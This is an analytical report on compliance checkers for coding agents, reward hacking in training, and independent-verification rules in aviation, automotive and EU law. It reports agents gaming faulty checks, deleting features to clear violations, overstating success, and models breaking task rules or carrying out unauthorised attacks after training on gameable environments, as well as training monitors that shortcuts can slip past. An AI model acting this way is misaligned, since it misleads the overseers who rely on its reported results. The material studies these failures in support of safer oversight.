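In four of its five runs with the CodeAssure checker, Haiku fixed only the reported call and stopped. CodeAssure then had nothing left to report, and each of those runs ended with three calls still broken. Without the checker, Haiku repaired the defect in all five runs. This defect belongs to the only group on which the checker's findings made a model perform worse, and this pull request accounts for the entire drop.

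Wynter concludes that Haiku, the smallest model, treated the findings as a complete list. That describes what Haiku did, but it was told to fix the findings, and it fixed the only one it had. The larger models, Sonnet and Fable, don't provide a clear contrast either, because they gave the parameter a default value in every run, with or without the checker. That change repairs all four calls at once, so they may never have looked for the other three.

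People can make the same inference when a tool doesn't flag something. In a survey reported in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), one developer worried that reviewers would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it." *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which reviews written by a language model redirected expert developers' attention. The experts found a larger number of minor issues but not of serious ones.

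Wynter suggests having the checker report every affected location, including uncertain ones, and instructing the agent to look for related problems. Reporting more uncertain locations would produce more false alarms, which agents sometimes act on, and the broader instruction could bring back the needless edits that agents make when they review code freely. CodeAssure now reports all four calls on this pull request, which fixes this example, but agents still tend to fix only what the checker lists.

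### Copilot and the free tools

Wynter also had GitHub Copilot review the pull requests and gave its comments to Haiku and Sonnet, which had one session to address them. Copilot ran at the "Balanced" setting, which GitHub's *Copilot code review effort levels are generally available* (2026) recommends for changes that need deeper analysis. Copilot repeatedly failed to review one of the defective pull requests, so the comparison covers 24 of them, with three runs each.

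Copilot's comments did not significantly change the repair rate. Haiku produced working repairs in 32% of runs with the comments, 26% without them, and 69% with CodeAssure. Sonnet's rate was 46% with or without the comments, and 90% with CodeAssure. Haiku also removed the feature in 13 of its 72 runs, and Sonnet did so in 9 of its runs.

However, Copilot had no custom review instructions, whereas CodeAssure had each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke. Teams can give Copilot their own rules in a file that it reads during a review, as GitHub's *Shape Copilot code review around your team* (2026) explains, but Wynter did not test Copilot with such a file. The comparison therefore shows that a general review misses violations of rules it was not given. It does not show whether CodeAssure would do better than Copilot if both had the same rules.

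The same difference affects a comparison with nine free static-analysis tools, which Wynter ran in their standard configurations without an agent. Together they detected 8 of the 31 defects, while CodeAssure detected all 31, seven of them only in part. The Rust compiler and Clippy, a Rust analyzer, together caught six. Some of those projects had written their rules into their build settings, so the build failed when the code broke them. Pylint reported all four broken calls in the example above, three more than CodeAssure. The other 23 defects broke project-specific rules that none of the free tools include by default. Semgrep and SonarQube accept custom rules, so a team that wrote them could catch some of these defects without buying a checker.

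Real projects may also have less complete rules than the ones CodeAssure received. CodeAssure earned its perfect score on defects planted by people who knew what it checked for.

### What the different instructions leave unexplained

CodeAssure made the largest difference on the five pull requests that were already correct. Working alone, Haiku edited code unnecessarily in 16 of 25 runs and Sonnet in all 25. Fable did so in 20 runs and deleted the feature in the other five. With CodeAssure, the agents didn't change the code in any of the 75 runs.

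But the agents working alone had instructions to review the change and fix its problems, which suggests that there are some. Agents in FixedBench also edited code that needed no repair. The agents with CodeAssure had instructions to fix its findings, and there were none, so the obvious response was to do nothing. The result shows that the checker raised no false alarms on five correct changes, but Wynter says that the study did not test whether a checker's finding nothing would keep an agent with a broad review task from making unnecessary edits.

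The main comparison has the same weakness. Besides giving agents the findings, the workflow with the checker used different instructions and allowed a second attempt, so some of the 43 to 48 points that Wynter reports may come from those changes. The results by type of defect suggest that the findings account for most of the points, since agents with the broad instruction repaired nearly everything they could see in the code. The effect of the deletion check is better supported, because both sides of that comparison had the same instructions and limit on attempts.

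Yuan and colleagues found that the wording of instructions can strongly affect how much code an agent deletes. They asked three models either to clean up obsolete code explicitly or simply to repair the program. On 40 tasks, the share of obsolete lines that the agents deleted was 28 to 37 percentage points lower with the general request, while the share of failing tests that they repaired changed much less. Deletion was the correct repair in these tasks but the wrong one in Wynter's, so the figures do not transfer directly.

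A better comparison would give every agent the same instructions, number of attempts and written rules, but show the checker's findings to only half the agents. Four of the ten projects had instruction files that described some of the rules, so even agents working alone were partly informed. Wynter did not vary whether agents got these descriptions. Other researchers can recompute the study's statistics from its public data, but they must sign a confidentiality agreement with CodeAssure Labs to see the exact instructions or the agents' changes.

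## What training rewards when a check decides success

An agent that deletes a feature to clear a violation may be repeating a tactic that worked in training. Coding agents learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, gets a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat whatever raised the score. When an automatic check sets the score, training rewards passing the check, whether or not the code does what the task required.

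### How a check becomes a reward

A round of training goes roughly like this:

1. The model receives a task, such as a bug report and the project's code, and attempts it many times.
2. A program runs tests on each result. An attempt typically scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the model so that the steps in high-scoring attempts become more probable and the steps in low-scoring attempts less probable.
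4. The adjusted model attempts more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

The algorithm has no information about why an attempt passed, so a false pass, one the agent earned without properly solving the task, strengthens the steps behind it just as a legitimate pass does. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on such unintended solutions. Researchers call the problem "reward hacking", which is specification gaming where the objective is a score. They use the term for gaming both during and after training.

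An invented example shows how training can make a shortcut more common. Suppose a model attempts an honest repair 90 times out of 100 and takes a shortcut 10 times. The bugs are hard, so honest repairs pass only 40% of the time, while the shortcut passes 80% of the time. That gives 36 honest passes and 8 false ones. Suppose a very simple form of training then discards the failures and teaches the model to imitate the passes in the same proportions. In the next round, the model takes the shortcut in 8 of every 44 attempts, or 18%, up from 10%.

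If *s* is the share of attempts that use the shortcut, *q* is the shortcut's pass rate and *p* is the pass rate of honest repairs, then

next *s* = *sq* / (*sq* + (1 − *s*)*p*).

| Rounds of training | Attempts using the shortcut | Attempts that pass | Attempts that honestly solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 44% | 36% |
| 1 | 18% | 47% | 33% |
| 3 | 47% | 59% | 21% |
| 5 | 78% | 71% | 9% |

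The pass rate rises every round while the model solves fewer tasks. Real training is more complicated, and a model's honest repairs usually improve too. If those repairs began passing the check more often than the shortcut does, the shortcut would gradually disappear under the same formula.

The formula gives a worse result when the check is defective and rejects correct solutions. Correct repairs then never pass, so training can reinforce only the shortcut. An agent that stops and reports the defect also scores zero, and training makes that response less likely.

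### Passes earned without solving the task

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team examined how often passing tests misled the training of its own models. The tasks came from GitHub pull requests. Each task's tests failed on the original code and passed once the developer's fix was in place. This shows that the tests can detect the fix, but not that they match the written instructions.

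Some instructions were only a few words long or depended on private discussions that the model could not read. Some tests checked behavior unrelated to the task. The team built an agent to find such tasks, and its best version reached an F1 of 81% against human labels when judging whether tests matched instructions. Poor tasks were much more common among those a model never solved, so some of the apparent difficulty came from faults in the tasks. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

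The team also looked for shortcuts in attempts by one of its models, Qwen-Turbo. It had already closed several known leaks in the training environments. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed. The team distinguished shortcuts that rely on a weakness in the environment from those that depend on what the agent chooses to look for.

After hardening, attempts using each of the five environmental shortcuts had below-average pass rates, from 41.5% to 56.6%. Hardening had apparently removed the shortcuts' advantage, but the model still tried them, and the most common one appeared in 30% of attempts. Attempts using each of the two shortcuts that depended on the agent's own searching still had above-average pass rates. One of these shortcuts appeared in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72.3% of those attempts passed. Under the simple training scheme in the invented example, its share of attempts would grow to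 5.2% in one round.

These are only weak correlations. If the model took shortcuts mainly on hard tasks, a low pass rate could hide a real advantage from taking them, so hardening may have achieved less than the figures suggest.

The team's other remedy was to monitor the model's behavior during training. The monitor examined the full record of each attempt and lowered the reward when it found a suspicious pattern. An agent periodically reviewed recent attempts for new kinds of shortcut and added any it found to the list of suspicious patterns. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the other two rows.

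| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitored model passed less often overall, so a developer who compared the two models by pass rate alone would have chosen the unmonitored one, which solved fewer tasks without shortcuts. Much as in the invented example, the unmonitored model's pass rate stayed high late in training while its passes without a detected shortcut fell sharply.

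But the same monitor was used to shape the training and to identify clean passes. Any shortcut it missed would count as a clean pass, and penalising only the shortcuts it caught could teach a model to favour the ones it missed. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward stays reliable as models improve, so developers must keep updating their checks. The results support updating the checks, but they don't show that developers can do so fast enough.

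### Letting agents report a broken task

An agent may be less inclined to game a defective check if it has another way to deal with it. Gomez (2026) tested this idea in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, using models that had finished training. An escalation channel is a tool that lets an agent report a problem to someone else instead of carrying on.

Gomez used nine difficult programming problems with faulty checks. Some checks rejected valid solutions, and others contained incorrect data. In the main experiment, agents had the reporting tool, a written policy that prohibited gaming the tests, both, or neither. A fifth condition added only a brief instruction against gaming to the prompt. Eight models from five companies attempted each problem five times under each condition, for 360 runs per condition and 1,800 in total. A run counted as gaming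 if either a model that read the final code or an automatic audit of the run detected gaming.

| What the agent had | Runs with gaming |
|---|---|
| Neither measure | 23.6% |
| Brief instruction in the prompt | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

With both measures, all eight models had their lowest rates of gaming, and six never gamed the check. The drop from 23.6% to 5.3% is far too large to be chance. The two measures seem to work independently. The tool alone cut gaming by 36% and the policy alone by 59%, so independent effects would leave a rate of about 6.2%, close to the actual 5.3%.

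All 19 remaining cases came from two Gemini models. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gamed the check slightly more often with either measure alone than with neither, but each of its rates is based on only 45 runs.

Agents did not use the tool as an excuse to give up. They solved 50.6% of problems with neither measure and 52.5% with both, according to independent correctness tests, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They filed 154 reports, and 153 identified the actual defect. Only two of the runs with a report also involved gaming.

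The agents could have mentioned the defect in their submitted answers under any condition. In 797 of the 1,800 runs (44.3%), they raised a concern about the check in their visible reasoning or code comments, but they did so in their answers in only 213 runs (11.8%). A developer who read only the answers would have missed most of these concerns.

Much of the tool's effect could have come from the prompt that introduced it, which told agents that reporting "is always preferable to gaming the tests". The brief instruction, with no tool, reduced gaming to 16.9%, against 15.0% with the tool, a difference of only seven runs. Gomez suggests repeating the test with a neutral description of the tool.

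The accuracy of the reports is also uncertain outside this experiment. Every problem that agents attempted with the tool had a defect to report. Gomez also ran nine problems with sound checks, and gaming was close to zero on them, but the agents didn't have the tool. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often agents would report a sound check as broken. If most checks are sound, even a low rate of such errors could make most reports false.

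All nine problems came from one source, and their gaming rates with neither measure in place ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%, so the average could be quite different on other problems. The definition of gaming was also strict, because it counted runs where the agent broke the rules of the test but still gave the developer working code. Of the roughly 193 runs counted as gaming in the main experiment, 70 ended with a correct solution.

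A false alarm from a static analyzer puts an agent in a similar position, because correct code cannot pass the check. When Semgrep flagged the network setting that BaxBench servers needed, models with a reporting tool could have reported the alert instead of removing the setting. Gomez did not test such alerts.

### How often current models cheat

The 23.6% in Gomez's experiment is not typical of current models, because every task was defective and Gomez left out six models that rarely gamed the checks in a first trial. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each one's rate over 25 scenarios. These averages range from 0.8% to 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

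| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models appear both near the middle and at the end of this list, so a model's developer is a poor guide to its rate. Small differences mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though according to Faisal it pays for the public ones itself. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. The scenarios are not compliance checks, so the rates can't be used to predict how often a model would game an encryption rule.

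Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on cybersecurity tasks with stated limits. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or did something the rules prohibited. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, gives cheating rates of 7.8% to 14.1% for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automatic monitor can miss cases.

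In a 2026 study of 8,600 real coding sessions, the research organisation Transluce found that agents severely overstated success in 1.8% of sessions and severely weakened review in 1.9%.

### Preference, misunderstanding or permission

A false pass alone does not show why the agent produced it. Training may have given the model a preference for passing checks. The model may have misunderstood the task and believed its solution was correct. Or the instruction, read literally, may have permitted the shortcut, in which case the model did what it was asked.

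The best evidence that training can create such a preference comes from *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Richard Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic researchers trained a large model in 80 environments they knew could be gamed. The model learned to game them, and in simulated security tests it then carried out unauthorised attacks to get a higher score. Before this training, the model never did so. Yet the trained model appeared well behaved in evaluations without a clear grader, so ordinary tests of its behaviour could easily have missed the problem.

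This comparison shows that training can cause gaming, but not how much of the gaming by released models comes from training, because the researchers chose the environments for their weaknesses. The near absence of gaming on Gomez's nine sound problems is consistent with a trained preference for passing, since a model with only that preference would have little need to cheat when honest work was enough.

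Misunderstanding is a plausible explanation when instructions are vague or tests cover the wrong thing, as in some of the Qwen Team's tasks, but it fits the AISI results less well. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about prohibited actions and then carrying them out, and Claude Mythos Preview recognising the rules but making exceptions for itself. Gomez's agents also often noticed that a check was defective, but those in the condition with neither measure may not have known which responses were allowed, because they had no written policy.

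Agents in that condition probably gamed the tests partly because it seemed permitted, since the policy alone removed more than half of the gaming. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. An agent could reasonably read that statement as describing what the user wanted. Similarly, Wynter's instruction to fix any problems included no requirement to keep the feature.

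Vaid's other results are harder to explain by permission alone. Nearly every agent copied a teammate's cheat when it was labeled "accepted", but most also copied one labeled "rejected". On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. These differences arose without further training, so an agent's recent context can also make gaming more likely.

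To separate the explanations, researchers could take versions of one model from before and after training on gameable checks and give both the same tasks. Some agents would be told that passing is enough, while others would receive an explicit prohibition. Before starting, each agent would also state what the task required. If only one explanation were true, the results should look like this:

| Explanation | Effect of the training | Effect of the prohibition | Agent's statement of the task |
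|---|---|---|---|
| Trained preference | Gaming rises | Much of the gaming remains | Correct |
| Misunderstanding | Little change | Gaming falls only if the wording clarifies the task | Wrong |
| Permission | Little change | Most of the gaming stops | Correct |

The explanations can also combine. Training might make a model more likely to read an ambiguous instruction as permission. Gaming would then increase after training but mostly stop when the instructions clearly prohibited it. The model's stated reasoning would not be enough to show which explanation is right, because it may leave out what actually influenced the model.

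Existing studies cover parts of this design. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* compares a model before and after training. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) varies how much the prompt reveals about a shortcut, and plants the shortcuts in advance so that a program can detect their use without a model's judgement. A company that uses coding agents can test variations of its own instructions, but it usually needs the developer's help to compare a model before and after training, because developers seldom release the earlier versions of their models.

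## What safety standards and auditors require of a checker

A company can decide who runs a check even if it never learns why its agent games the check. Industries whose software can kill people had trouble with authors checking their own work long before coding agents existed, because people also overlook their own mistakes and have reasons to call their work finished. These industries' standards restrict who may verify software and when a company may trust a program to do it.

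### Aircraft software and the second person

DO-178C is the main guidance for software on civil aircraft. The American regulator, the FAA, accepts it as one way to comply with the law, but not the only one (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). Software gets a level based on the worst effect its failure could have, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety).

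At Levels A and B, DO-178C requires "independence" for much of the verification, meaning that someone other than an item's developer must verify it. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA report for the FAA, sets out where this applies. The requirement covers 13 results at Level B and nearly twice as many at Level A. At Level B, for example, an independent person must confirm that the source code matches the detailed specification, that the algorithms are accurate, and that the compiled program does what the specification describes. Three of the 13 results concern the tests themselves, such as whether they exercise every statement in the code.

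The aviation software standard DO-178C lets authors verify their own code at Levels C and D, where a failure would do less harm than at Levels A and B. Quality assurance staff must still be independent.

Holloway and Graydon point out that DO-178C protects against software that departs from its specification, but not against a bad specification. Formal proof has the same limit.

### When nobody checks the tool

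DO-178C lets a company use a tool in place of a human verifier. If the company relies on the tool's output without verifying it, it must first "qualify" the tool by producing evidence that the tool works as intended. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, explains that the amount of evidence depends on the software's level and on the harm a faulty tool could do. The table, based on one published by the testing company Rapita Systems, gives the qualification level for each case, with level 1 the strictest and level 5 the least strict.

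| What a faulty tool could do | Software A | Software B | Software C | Software D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Miss an error, when the company has also dropped another step because of the tool | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Miss an error, with no other step dropped | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A coding agent that writes flight software belongs in the first row, and an agent that only reviews it belongs in the second or third. A reviewing agent would move from the third row to the second if a company stopped testing for a type of flaw because the agent looks for it.

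A tool doesn't need to be qualified if someone verifies everything it produces. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), extends this principle to AI in a paper for a September 2026 conference, where it says AI tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". Otherwise, a company that relies on a tool in safety-related work should qualify it to a level that matches the risk.

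A company could therefore use an unqualified agent to write the code and put its effort into the checker. Pothon describes a similar arrangement for conventional code generators. One generator writes the code, a second writes its own version, and a comparison program looks for differences. The first generator needs no qualification, and the second generator and comparison program together need only qualification level 5, even for Level A software. Without them, the first generator would need level 1. However, this arrangement doesn't let the company reduce its testing, as a qualified generator might.

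Qualifying a language model as the checker would be difficult. Charrier (2026), an engineer at the software company Wind River, argues in the presentation *AI-Based Tooling* that a model's probabilistic output fits poorly with a process built around predictable tools. Charrier also questions whether anyone can estimate a model's rates of false positives and missed errors. In the studies of triage and review, those rates changed greatly with the model, the prompt and the kind of flaw, which supports this concern. Charrier concludes that a person must stay involved until the qualification standard changes. EASA warns that merely placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and includes training and the power to override the system in the person's role.

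*AI-based Tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a project on open-source software in safety-critical systems, lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, which has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. ED-324, an aviation standard on AI, was planned for publication at the end of 2026.

### Whether a second model is independent

EASA's paper does not address whether a second session of the same model, or a different model, would count as independent verification. The answers below are inferences from existing rules rather than official rulings.

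A second session of the same model would almost certainly not count as an independent checker. DO-178C's definition of independence refers to a person other than the developer, and *What Is DO-178C*, a guide from the vendor Jama Software, contrasts this with a second pass by the author. A new session differs from the first only in lacking the earlier conversation.

Treating the reviewer as a tool doesn't help much if it is another session of the model that wrote the code, because the two sessions share nearly everything. DO-330, the companion document on tool qualification, requires a company that uses one tool to verify another to guard against both making the same error. Separate teams might develop the two tools, or the second might use a different technical method. Pothon adds that the tools can't share components such as code libraries, and that even writing both in the same programming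 language might be a problem.

Models from two companies have a better case, because separate teams built them. However, their training data may overlap and their errors tend to coincide, so a regulator could reasonably demand measurements of how often both miss the same flaw. A theorem prover or static analyzer is more naturally described as a different technical method. Pothon's reading is personal, published after an industry forum could not agree on the question.

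The disagreement is partly about the purpose of independence. Holloway and Graydon report that DO-178C rarely gives reasons for its objectives, and that the committee that wrote it broadly agreed on the objectives but not on the reasons. A sufficiently different model might partly serve if the purpose is to catch an author's misreading of the specification, but no model would do if the purpose is to have someone who can refuse approval and answer for the decision.

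For the two strictest tool qualification levels, the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024) concludes that a tool's developer should not also write the test cases that validate the tool. This is an industry group's interpretation, not official policy. By analogy, an agent that writes a project's compliance checks should not write the tests for those checks.

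### Cars and the reviewer's boss

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, grades hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most serious. It requires independent "confirmation measures", which are reviews, audits and assessments of whether the safety work was adequate. At the lower levels of independence, the reviewer must be a different person from the author. At the next level, the reviewer must not report to the same direct superior. A safety assessment at ASIL D requires the highest level, where the reviewer must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

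The upper grades address pressure as well as blind spots. A colleague may see a flaw but keep quiet because the manager they share with the developer wants to ship. By inference, a model that the development team runs and instructs would not meet the upper grades, even if a different company made it. If a separate department ran the model, any independence would come from that department.

ISO 26262 requires a company to consider first whether a faulty tool could introduce a safety-related error or fail to detect one. If so, the company estimates how confident it can be that the rest of the process will prevent or catch the tool's mistakes. If that confidence is high, the tool needs no qualification. If it is medium or low, the company must justify its trust in the tool, for example by testing it or evaluating how its maker developed it.

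A reviewing model could be one of those later steps, since this test does not require a person. But it is hard to show that the model deserves high confidence. In Song's experiment, reviews by models from two different companies together missed 43% of the planted errors. Those errors were not in automotive code, but a carmaker would need to show a much lower miss rate on its own code.

### A checker that developers can run themselves

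Carmakers also use MISRA, a set of coding guidelines for critical systems. C permits many constructs that are easy to get wrong, so MISRA C restricts programmers to a safer part of the language. Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2026), in *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*, explain that MISRA C guidelines are mandatory, required or advisory. A programmer may depart from a required guideline only with a justification. Such a departure resembles a suppressed warning, except that a reviewer can examine the reason for it.

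Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked five chatbots for C++ code that was "100% compliant" with MISRA. A static analyzer found 13 to 67 violations in each program, though no program was longer than 69 lines. The program with the fewest violations did not compile. When Umer showed ChatGPT one line that broke a rule and identified the rule, ChatGPT corrected the line. Each chatbot wrote only one program, and the models are now old.

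In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent trial in which Amazon Web Services and AUMOVIO, a German automotive supplier, built an assistant with three tools, called "generate", "edit" and "verify". The "verify" tool compares code with rules modelled on MISRA and AUTOSAR, a standard for the structure of automotive software. The agent can run this tool, and a developer can run it on any code at any time. Zinovyeva and colleagues argue that a check is unreliable if the agent can skip it.

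Before the trial, they had several models write 822 functions that AUMOVIO's engineers had already written for production, and scored both versions. The table gives the average number of violations per function.

| Author | C, coding rules | C, architecture rules | C++, coding rules | C++, architecture rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained further on selected AUMOVIO code | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
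| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

Zinovyeva and colleagues reject the conclusion that the models write better C than the engineers whose code runs in real vehicles, even though every model scored better. The scoring program only searches for text patterns, and it gives better scores to functions that check every input. When a function receives the address of some data, a model typically adds a test that the address is not empty, while an engineer may leave the test out because the calling code has already made it. The scoring program counts the engineer's version as a violation. The extra tests take up memory and make the code's timing harder to predict, which matters in a small controller inside a car.

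The models' prompts also included the rules used for scoring. Nobody compiled the generated functions or tested whether they worked. The figures therefore measure how closely the code resembles the patterns recommended in the rules, not whether it complies with MISRA.

Nine AUMOVIO developers then used the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. Zinovyeva and colleagues report "verify" as the most-used tool, but it got only four of ten selections in a survey that allowed several answers, and the other two tools got three each. Developers also ran "verify" on code that people had written, which is a more informative result than the ranking. They remained cautious about the assistant's output. Only one of the nine said that it always conformed to the rules, five said most of the time, two said sometimes and one said never.

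Letting developers start the check protects against an agent that skips it or misreports the result, but not against code written to suit the check, because "verify" applies the same rules that the agent uses while writing. Zinovyeva and colleagues recommend keeping the checker independent of the generator and warn that two models from one family may miss the same defect. The trial did not measure how many real faults the tool found or missed.

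### Where the law accepts self-assessment

Most software is not safety-critical, and its makers can often certify it themselves. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for hardware and software products sold in the EU. Products must protect the confidentiality of data, for example by encrypting it, where the manufacturer's risk assessment makes this relevant. A product's category determines who may judge whether it complies.

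| Category | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Games, word processors | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, operating systems, routers | The manufacturer, if it fully applies recognised standards or a suitable certification scheme; otherwise a third party |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, software that runs virtual machines | A third party |
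| Critical | Smartcards, smart-meter gateways | A third party, or a mandatory EU certification scheme if the European Commission imposes one |

The Commission estimated when it proposed the law in 2022 that about 90% of products would be in the ordinary category. Manufacturers of free and open-source software in the "important" classes may also assess their own products if they publish their technical documentation. The law mostly doesn't cover websites and online services unless a product depends on them to work.

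The law entered into force on 10 December 2024. Under the text as adopted, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most other obligations apply from 11 December 2027.

For self-assessed products, the law does not require the checker to be independent of the developer. This implies that one model could write the code, review it in the same session and draft the documentation. The manufacturer must still assess the risks, test the product and declare on its sole responsibility that the product complies. Authorities can demand the documentation later, and the most serious breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

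When the law requires a third party to assess a product, that party must be independent of the product and its manufacturer. A model that the manufacturer runs would not qualify, whichever company built it. The third party might use a model as a tool but would remain responsible for the result.

### The Delve dispute

A third party helps only if it examines the evidence. In March 2026, anonymous critics alleged that no third party had done so for hundreds of customers of Delve, an American start-up whose software automates compliance work. The dispute concerns audits of companies, not coding agents, but it illustrates what can happen when a company needs a certificate more than it needs the controls the certificate covers.

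DeepDelver made the allegations in *Delve*, a post that drew on a leaked spreadsheet and leaked reports. The American Bazaar quotes its claim that the company Delve gave customers "fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests, and processes that never happened". The post also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then approved without proper examination. According to the blog Development Corporate, the investigation found identical passages, including the same grammatical errors, in 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports.

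Delve denied the allegations. In a statement quoted by Infinity Compliance, the company said that it does not act as an auditor and has "never signed an audit report", and that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final reports. In early April, Delve said it had not commented earlier because of continuing cybersecurity and forensic investigations. It also parted ways with its backer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, which removed Delve from its directory, Infinity Compliance reports. None of this establishes whether the allegations are true.

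The repeated wording is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because audit reports use much standard language and customers of the same software may describe similar controls in the same words. Shared errors suggest a common template, but a template can be filled in honestly. The more serious allegation is that someone wrote the auditors' conclusions before the auditors examined the evidence. If so, the reports lacked the independence that gives a SOC 2 opinion its value, whether a person, a template or a language model wrote them.

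Fraud is not necessary for a company to prefer the certificate to the controls. Let *C* be the cost of the controls and *B* the losses from breaches that they save the company itself. Let *V* be the value of the sales that depend on the certificate, and *d* the chance that an auditor refuses it when the controls are missing. Installing the controls pays only if

*C* < *B* + *dV*.

Suppose the controls cost $100,000 and save the company $30,000 in expected losses, while the certificate brings in $500,000. The controls pay for themselves only if *d* is above 14%. If the auditor approves everyone, the company is $70,000 better off without the controls. *B* excludes customers' losses, even though customers may bear much of the harm from a breach. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, so it can look for one with a low *d*.

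The same formula applies to self-assessment, where *d* is the chance that authorities discover the missing controls and *V* is what the manufacturer would lose in fines and sales. A manufacturer that expects few inspections has little financial reason to prefer a coding agent that finds more violations over one that reports none.

Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, a commentary that does not vouch for the allegations it discusses, argues that SOC 2 had already become a "checkbox exercise". Customers have some reason to look beyond the certificate, since IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies may be liable if the certifications they relied on prove flawed.
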